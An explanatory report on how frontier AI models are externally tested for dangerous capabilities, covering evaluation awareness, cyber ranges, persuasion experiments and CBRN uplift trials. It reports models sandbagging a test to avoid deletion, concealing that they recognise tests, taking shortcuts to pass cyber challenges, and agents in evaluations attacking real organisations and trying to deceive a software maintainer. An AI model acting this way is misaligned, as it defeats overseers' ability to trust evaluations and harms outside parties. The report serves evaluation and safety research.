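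Cyber tests have become outdated just as quickly. Gemini 3 Pro solved all but one of the hard challenges in Google's older set, and Google has retired several other cyber tests because they added little information. The success rate on Irregular's hard tasks rose from almost zero to roughly 60%. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

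Testers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but if the new test is too hard, its scores may not show how close a model came to succeeding. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 on the newer challenges doesn't show whether it failed at the first step or the last. Giving partial credit for completed steps lets testers see a model getting closer before it succeeds.

### When models recognise a test

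Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. A model that detects a test of a dangerous capability might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of propensity, it might behave better than it would in ordinary use. Repeating the test won't correct either problem, because the model can behave the same misleading way every time.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 collaboration in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score. This shows that a model can sandbag, but because the researchers had planted a reason to fail, it doesn't show how often models do so in normal testing.

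Figures from 2026 suggest that models commonly know they are being tested, and often don't show it. In UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which O'Brien also reports, the model identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on the model to mention its suspicions would have missed most of them. The 80% figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which the model mistakes real use for a test, since a model that always suspected a test would score 100%.

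A model can recognise a test without this changing the result much. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns that Opus 4.6 uses to represent being tested, then repeated some of its behavioural tests. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects on other tests. One interpretation is that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic also suggested that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would show the same caution in real use. Mowshowitz says this second interpretation should not be very difficult to test.

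Developers have continued to report evaluation awareness in newer models. In its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic described "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" that seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this awareness significantly more often than earlier models. In September, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra listed evaluation awareness among the limits on what the company's alignment tests can show.

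The Frontier Model Forum recommends investigating surprisingly low scores on capability tests, since they may come from a faulty set-up or deliberate underperformance. Propensity tests often have no expected score to compare with, so testers rely more on making the situation realistic and examining what happens inside the model.

### What a report must disclose

Readers can judge a test's depth only if the report explains how the testers ran it. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard called STREAM for this purpose, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in chemistry and biology, and has 28 criteria. For judging depth, the most useful are probably these:

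- which version of the model the testers used, and which safeguards were active
- how they elicited its best performance
- an example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary
- the number of questions and runs, and the uncertainty in the score
- how people performed on the same test, and who those people were
- what score would have ruled the capability in or out, and whether the testers chose it beforehand

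If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. On the best-reported test in each, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. All three authors had helped write STREAM, which did not exist when the companies published their reports, so the scores are more useful for showing what was missing than for judging the companies.

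McCaslin and colleagues favour fixing the standard of success in advance because it stops testers from moving the threshold after seeing the score. The Frontier Model Forum sees the same benefit but notes that testers often discover flaws in a new method only while using it. A report could satisfy both concerns by stating the original threshold and explaining any later change.

Later proposals have widened the list. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds the question of how uncertainty about elicitation could affect scores and comparisons between models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) offers a checklist called VERSIO-AI, which its authors hope will be added to individual fields' existing reporting guidelines. For tasks that use tools, AISI wants testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early.

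STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a badly designed test. It also leaves out red teaming and controlled trials, which are among the deepest tests and the ones where outside experts often contribute most. Google's two-sentence account of the outside chemical and biological testing of Gemini 3 Pro gives the method and the main finding, but not the number of experts, the hours they spent or the scenarios they tried.

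## Cyber attacks and persuasion: domains that outsiders can test well

How deeply outsiders can test a model depends a good deal on the danger they are looking for. A domain is easier to test from outside when it meets four conditions:

- Testers can check whether the model succeeded.
- They can simulate the task safely.
- People who don't work for the developer have the necessary expertise.
- Testers can design a realistic test without secret information.

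Outsiders can still test a domain that fails one of these conditions, but they may have to run a shallower test or get help from the developer or a government. Cyber attacks and persuasion meet most of the conditions. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Condition | Cyber attacks | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Checking success | Good: software can verify most results, though models sometimes take shortcuts | Good: researchers can measure changes in opinion or behaviour |
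| Safe simulation | Fair: safe only while the model can't harm real systems | Good for small decisions by volunteers, poor for elections or radicalisation |
| Outside expertise | Good: government institutes and security firms have it | Good: social scientists, debaters and fundraisers have it |
| No need for secrets | Mostly good: many tests use publicly known flaws, but testers must keep new ones secret until someone fixes them | Good: anyone can design a test, though the transcripts may be sensitive |

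### Cyber attacks

A capture-the-flag challenge is easy to score because the model either finds a hidden piece of text or doesn't. Software can check this, so testers can run many attempts without an expert reading each one. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

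Even this kind of scoring can be wrong, because a model that reaches the flag by an unintended shortcut passes without showing the skill that the challenge was meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some tests add a second check to catch such shortcuts. In ExploitGym, a public benchmark described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets credit only if it retrieves the flag and an AI judge confirms that it used the intended flaw.

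Real attacks usually take many steps across several computers. To imitate them, testers build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the whole attack.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

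Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88% (exact 95% confidence intervals). These ranges overlap so much that these results alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better.

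"Cooling Tower", the simulated attack on industrial equipment, provides stronger evidence. The earlier checkpoint had failed to complete it, but within weeks the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had been right to warn against reading much into the earlier failure, and it concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

AISI's set of narrower tasks is also close to its limit. Only six of them take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI had kept the token budget low to compare models over time. Without that cap, AISI says, success rates are so high that it can't calculate how long a task the models can handle. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

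#### What the simulations leave out

AISI's ranges are easier targets than most companies would be. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, an attacker who set off alarms might lose access at step 5 and never reach step 32. AISI therefore claims only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, and says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

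The ranges could also understate what a model can do, because the token limit was still limiting performance. These two errors may not cancel out, since more tokens might help a model finish a long attack without helping it avoid detection. AISI is building ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would directly test whether models can avoid detection.

Irregular has filled part of the gap with challenges that test models on real software and hardware. It gave 226 of them to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released with restrictions on its cyber abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws, but Irregular saw none succeed against a target with all its protections in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

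OpenAI's own experts got a more alarming result than Irregular did. They found that Astra could develop working attacks on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system without expert guidance. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability is largely about attacks on hardened systems, and a reader who relied only on Irregular's results would not have known that Astra had reached it. Different test conditions may explain some of the gap. OpenAI gave the model web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without public internet access.

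#### What models do without being asked

Outsiders can also use simulations to test propensity. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with something the target relies on, such as shared software.

*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although they appear in the system card. In the announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. Both results could be correct, since a model may respect limits in one situation and ignore them in another. But someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that the problem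 was largely solved.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is easy to study from outside because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. The largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at UK AISI and the University of Oxford. The paper, first published as a preprint in June 2026 and since revised, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers publicly registered their designs before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

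In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

In most groups, the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

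| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The effects are relative to the control group. In the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

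The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. A tester who capped the length of a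 model's replies to save money could therefore miss most of its advantage.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants about the same proposals again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This follow-up, which the researchers hadn't registered in advance, suggests that one conversation has little lasting influence. They did not test the effect of talking to a persuasive AI every week.

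There are other reasons to be careful about applying these results to elections. The participants were paid volunteers willing to discuss politics with a stranger. Giving away part of a £1 bonus matters much less than changing a vote. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, although a real campaigner could. A friend or doctor might also be more persuasive than any of the strangers in the study.

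Even with these limits, the study measures the danger far more directly than the outside test of Gemini 3 Pro, which looked for harmful material rather than changes of opinion. That test is still useful, since extremist material can do harm however persuasive the model is in conversation. But the AI in the persuasion study changed people's minds mainly by giving them information about ordinary policy questions, and a grader looking for extremist content would have had little reason to object. A model could answer all of the Gemini test's roughly 75,000 prompts acceptably and still be more persuasive than a world-champion debater.

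A developer could not easily repeat the whole study before each release, because the main experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and needed hundreds of human persuaders. A smaller test could compare a new model with an older one whose effect on people is already known, using the same proposals and no human experts. This would probably detect a large increase in persuasive ability. The outside group would need consenting participants and access to the new model, but no secret information. It might still have to protect its transcripts. UK AISI does not let researchers share most of its own, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model.

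### When cyber tests reached real systems

In 2026, several cyber evaluations affected real people and organisations. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's August investigation. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

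AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident during the institute's own external testing. The institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

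AISI had given the models internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, so they did not escape from a sealed environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July through general monitoring and contained it within about an hour.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given this set-up. AISI agrees that its choices contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. However, agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were out of scope. The prompt did not specifically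 tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but relying on instructions alone would be risky.

#### The effect on coverage

Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). AISI had already stopped all evaluations related to its own incident and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Both responses were reasonable, because a safety test that attacks real organisations causes some of the harm it is supposed to prevent.

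The halt nevertheless interrupted outside testing at a major developer in one of the domains where outsiders had the most to offer. Outsiders could still have tried Anthropic's public models with the filters on, but that would mostly have tested the safeguards. Earlier results remained valid for the versions tested, but AISI's experience with two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggests that such results can go out of date quickly. To interpret outside cyber tests of an Anthropic model released around the time of the halt, a reader needs to know when the tests took place and which version the testers used.

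Developers can't halt testing of open-weight models in the same way, because anyone can download and run them. AISI found that a recent open-weight model performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Outsiders can therefore still test models fairly close to the frontier when a developer withdraws access to its best ones, but those tests can't show how dangerous the developer's best models are.

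#### Conditions for testing now

AISI responded to its incident by changing how it runs cyber tests:

- Staff must actively justify giving a model internet access, and the institute is adding detailed controls over what models can reach from its cyber ranges.
- New monitoring will watch each evaluation as it runs and be able to flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Staff will check that the model can solve the task by the intended route.
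- Test designers should assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and limit in advance what it could do.

The institute published an update on its security changes on 1 October and said that work remained.

These conditions make testing safer but could make it less realistic. A model without internet access might fail because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download. Testers can reduce this problem by supplying common tools in advance, though they may not think of everything a model would look for. Offline testing can still reveal a lot. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, and the model found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Reports should state what the model could reach and which tools it had.

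Cyber evaluations can also be hard to monitor in practice. AISI plans to do this partly by reading summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that when AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyber attacks. If developers can't supply the summaries reliably, testers will have to depend more on watching the model's actions, which may give them less time to stop an attack before it reaches someone outside the test.

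## Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: uneven testing

Testers can measure cyber risks by letting a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let a model help someone make a real weapon, so they test CBRN risks with questions, role-play and harmless stand-ins. These substitutes are much better developed for biological risks than for chemical, radiological or nuclear ones.

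The four kinds of weapon also work differently. A biological weapon spreads a disease or a toxin made by a living thing, and a chemical weapon poisons people. A nuclear weapon causes a nuclear explosion, while a radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without one. Someone who can test a model's knowledge of virology may not be able to judge whether its answers about reactor fuel are dangerous.

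A developer that reports "CBRN testing" may have tested mostly for one of the four risks. In the CBRN section of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the threat models and nearly all the tests focus on biology.

The table gives a rough comparison of the four parts.

| | Who can test it | Tests in use | What developers publish | What blocks deeper tests |
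|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Non-profits, firms, universities, governments | Many question sets, tasks with tools, expert role-play, one large laboratory trial | Scores on named tests, some from outsiders | Cost, time, laboratory safety |
| Chemistry | Governments, some firms | A few question sets, expert role-play | Short summaries, often merged with biology | Toxic materials, legal bans on making weapons, low priority |
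| Radiological | Governments, a few specialists | Graded answers, expert role-play | A few sentences, mostly from Google | Few experts, no safe practical trial |
| Nuclear | Mainly governments | Graded answers, expert role-play, government tests | A few sentences from Google; government results are secret | Classified information |

### Biology

Developers can choose from many public or semi-public biology tests. These are among the most common:

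- The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio, asks models to work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. Some questions include images.
- LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests practical research skills such as understanding laboratory protocols and DNA sequences.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a set of multiple-choice questions whose biology and chemistry parts serve as an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge.

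Many of these tests are now saturated. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to someone who worked on the laboratory trial described below, writing in a post published by METR (2026).

Newer tests let the model act instead of only answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology with software: programming laboratory robots, designing pieces of DNA, and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. The researchers also ran robot instructions written by o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model, in a real laboratory, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly. Success on the computer carried over to the laboratory, at least for a routine job a robot could do.

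In November 2026, OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 everyday laboratory tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presents the benchmark as a way to make models more useful to scientists. But a novice would need the same skill to work out why an experiment failed, so outside testers could use a similar benchmark to test for dangerous capabilities.

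Expert exercises can reveal dangers that question sets don't. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes an exercise in which 8 internal and 7 external experts worked through specific attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would increase an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that the model was substantially more helpful than web searches in some parts of the process. This exercise, together with the model's general capabilities, was the main reason Google DeepMind decided that the model had reached the CBRN alert.

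Google DeepMind also had independent groups test Deep Think for CBRN risks using their own methods. The groups found that some answers were specific enough to act on, but others contained errors only an expert would notice. Testing was still under way, with only interim results available, when the company released the model with extra safeguards.

### The laboratory trial

The most realistic public test of biological risk so far is a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, a non-profit now called Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the full results.

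Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

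The preregistered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher success rate at 21 of them.

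Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, the true effect has a 95% probability of being within that range, which includes both a moderate decrease and a large increase in the chance of success.

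For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, the top of that range would mean about 15% succeed with a model. I think a developer would have to take that increase seriously for a weapon that could cause mass casualties. The trial therefore makes very large uplift from these models unlikely but doesn't show that they were safe.

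#### Why the trial can't settle what 2026 models do

The tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Outside forecasters made a similar mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them. According to METR, the results led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable for mid-2025 models, but the results aren't much help in judging later ones.

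The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model diagnose a problem. On the other hand, the researchers provided the laboratory and supplies, and let people practise the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to find the materials and connect all the steps, so we can't treat the trial's success rates as the chance that a novice could make a weapon.

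A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), provides more direct evidence that newer models might do better. Researchers at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task, the only one in which participants with models had a lower final success rate than those without.

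In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials for this task had requested the right ones. Since only 12 of them completed the task, lack of hands-on skill appeared to be the main obstacle. However, many had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA and another 4 used the wrong method. That left only 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

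Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift, but the researchers checked the advice, not whether novices could carry it out. The people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case good advice would help the others less than the 41% figure suggests.

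#### Newer trials

No laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have reported results yet. The newest uplift trial is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection. Reflection compared an early checkpoint of its model, Beam, with another model, Kimi K3. Novices used them to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 features that a workable plan would need, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

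Reflection acknowledges that the trial was small, that one result was a significant outlier and that the findings were not statistically significant. It still concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. A trial this small can't establish that, and comparing two models doesn't by itself show how much better either is than a web search. Reflection also ran the trial itself, so it isn't external testing. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

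Computer-based studies tend to find larger effects. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of tasks than novices with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect, but nearly all their participants were beginners, and they could check this for only one task.

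#### Why there are so few trials

Staff and time are bigger obstacles than money. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial took four people working full-time for more than a year, and people who can organise such work are hard to find. Four frontier models came out while it was running, and developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

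The METR post suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether quicker tests are good predictors. Each trial could include several models, since adding one costs little once the participants are in place. Each new model would go some months without a trial, which might be tolerable if the developer can strengthen its safeguards after release. This schedule would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

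The worst biological attacks might come from a trained team that uses a model to design something new, and studies of novices following established methods give little information about that risk. Trials with experts would be even harder to run than trials with novices, because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when nobody knows the right answer, and the research itself could produce dangerous knowledge.

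### Chemistry

Many developers group chemistry and biology into one category, which makes it hard to see how much chemistry testing they do. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" capability in a combined biological and chemical domain, but the tests that the Future of Life Institute lists for the model cover biology, including the four areas that SecureBio, an external evaluator, tested. The institute says the evaluations prioritized biological capabilities.

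In November 2025, the institute found extensive biology testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but no chemical evaluation. The biology testing covered six kinds of task, several of them developed with outside groups, and covered help for both novices and advanced research programmes.

Anthropic's later documents show more attention to chemistry, but it isn't clear how much. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for CBRN risks. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic says it assessed the model's capabilities in "chemical and biological weapons". This shows that Anthropic considered both risks, but not whether there was a chemistry test that could have produced a worrying result, or whether an outsider ran one.

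The same question applies to the model that Anthropic released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards. The version for general use has extra protection in areas "such as biology and cybersecurity". That protection may well extend to chemistry, but it isn't evidence about what the model can do without it.

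According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported chemical weapons development "in small ways" when operating a computer. This is evidence that the models sometimes give such help, but it does not show whether the help made any practical difference.

When Google DeepMind released Deep Think in August 2025, it still relied on outsiders for routine open-ended assessment of chemical risks. By November, Google was reporting internal red teaming of Gemini 3 Pro in all four CBRN domains. In chemistry, the answers lacked correct, detailed instructions, so they would mainly save an attacker time in gathering public information.

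External testers assessed chemical and biological risks together for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Experts playing attackers found much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's information accurate but too general for a malicious user to act on. Google also combined the findings for Gemini 3 Pro, described earlier, so readers can't tell whether either model was equally unhelpful in both areas.

A practical chemistry trial would face legal and safety problems. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development and production of chemical weapons and restricts work with the most dangerous substances. Researchers could probably design harmless tasks that require similar skills, as Active Site did in biology, but choosing them would take experts on real weapons, many of whom are government employees or contractors. Until someone runs such a trial, expert role-play is probably the most thorough chemistry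 test that outsiders can offer.

### Radiological and nuclear risks

Google has published more than most developers about outside testing of these two risks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the external testers asked single questions about every stage of an attack and then longer series of questions about the most dangerous topics. They graded how accurate the answers were, how easily someone could act on them, and how much potential they had for misuse. They found the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. They did not measure uplift.

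For Gemini 3 Pro, the testers rated the model's potential for malign misuse as "moderate" on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Google adds that the answers were not complete or actionable enough to give significant uplift. It doesn't describe a comparison group or a web search baseline for this test, so the statement about uplift may be an inference from the quality of the answers.

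Google doesn't give a rating on this scale for Gemini 2.5 Pro or define the four levels, so readers can't conclude that the risk rose from negligible to moderate between the two models. "Moderate" might mean that the model gave a few risky answers, or that most of its answers would be useful to an attacker who already had radioactive material. If Google had published ratings for both models and defined each level in a sentence, readers could at least have seen the direction of change.

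Google describes the outside findings as consistent with its own but doesn't explain one difference. Its internal red team found the nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, though they contained little that was not already on the web. The outside testers found radiological and nuclear answers, taken together, insufficiently actionable. Perhaps the radiological answers were weaker, or the two groups used different standards. Separate results for each domain would have resolved this.

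#### Testing by governments

Private testers can compare a model's answers to nuclear questions with public information, but they can't easily recognise when a model has worked out something that governments keep secret. A person with the necessary clearance could recognise it but couldn't publish the details. In the United States, the law treats much information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government.

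Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, which has assessed Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks since 2024. Anthropic has not published the results. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had also built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

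The NNSA's assessments may be the deepest nuclear testing any developer has had, but the public has very little evidence to judge them by. The agency could publish the kind of independent statement McCaslin and colleagues proposed for chemistry and biology, in which it would say which model version it tested, how long it had, and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusion. This shouldn't reveal weapons secrets. STREAM doesn't cover radiological or nuclear tests, so developers have less guidance on what to disclose about them.

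The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical capability but none for nuclear and radiological risks, which it lists only as an area for further research. OpenAI may have changed this since, but its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra discusses the threshold for cyber attacks and mentions none for nuclear or radiological weapons. If there still isn't one, an outside tester could report a worrying nuclear result without triggering any particular response under the framework.

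### Whether biology deserves most of the effort

Developers have a serious reason to prioritize biological risks. A contagious disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it, so the worst case could be a pandemic. Chemical and radiological attacks can kill many people, but the attacker's supply of material limits the harm. A nuclear explosion could also be catastrophic, but governments guard the necessary material closely, and a chatbot can't supply it. Many biological materials and tools are easier to obtain because they have ordinary uses in research and medicine.

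I find this defence fairly convincing for nuclear weapons when the attacker is an individual or a small group. It is weaker when the attacker is a government that already has the material and lacks only expertise. Private testers are also least able to assess this case.

The case for putting biology ahead of chemistry is less clear. Access to materials is not enough without the skill to use them, and few novices in the Active Site trial could finish even simplified laboratory work. A terrorist group might choose chemistry because it seems more likely to work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then killed people with the nerve agent sarin, including in the 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground. A model that made chemical attacks easier could do great harm without causing a pandemic.

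The value of one more test also depends on how many a developer has already run in the same field. Suppose it has run six biology tests and no chemistry tests. A seventh biology test might have a 1% chance of revealing a serious danger that the others missed, while a first chemistry test might have a 10% chance of revealing one. At equal cost, the biology test is worth more only if finding a biological danger matters more than ten times as much as finding a chemical one.

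These numbers are invented, and someone who expects a pandemic to be a thousand times worse than a chemical attack could still prefer the biology test. But developers rarely have to choose between the two. A set of chemistry questions takes a few days to run, and the experts needed for a deeper chemistry or nuclear exercise are mostly not the virologists needed for biology tests. The size of the worst case is a good reason to spend more on biology, but it does little to justify releasing a model with no chemistry test.

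## Autonomy: what it means to test it and why testing is thin

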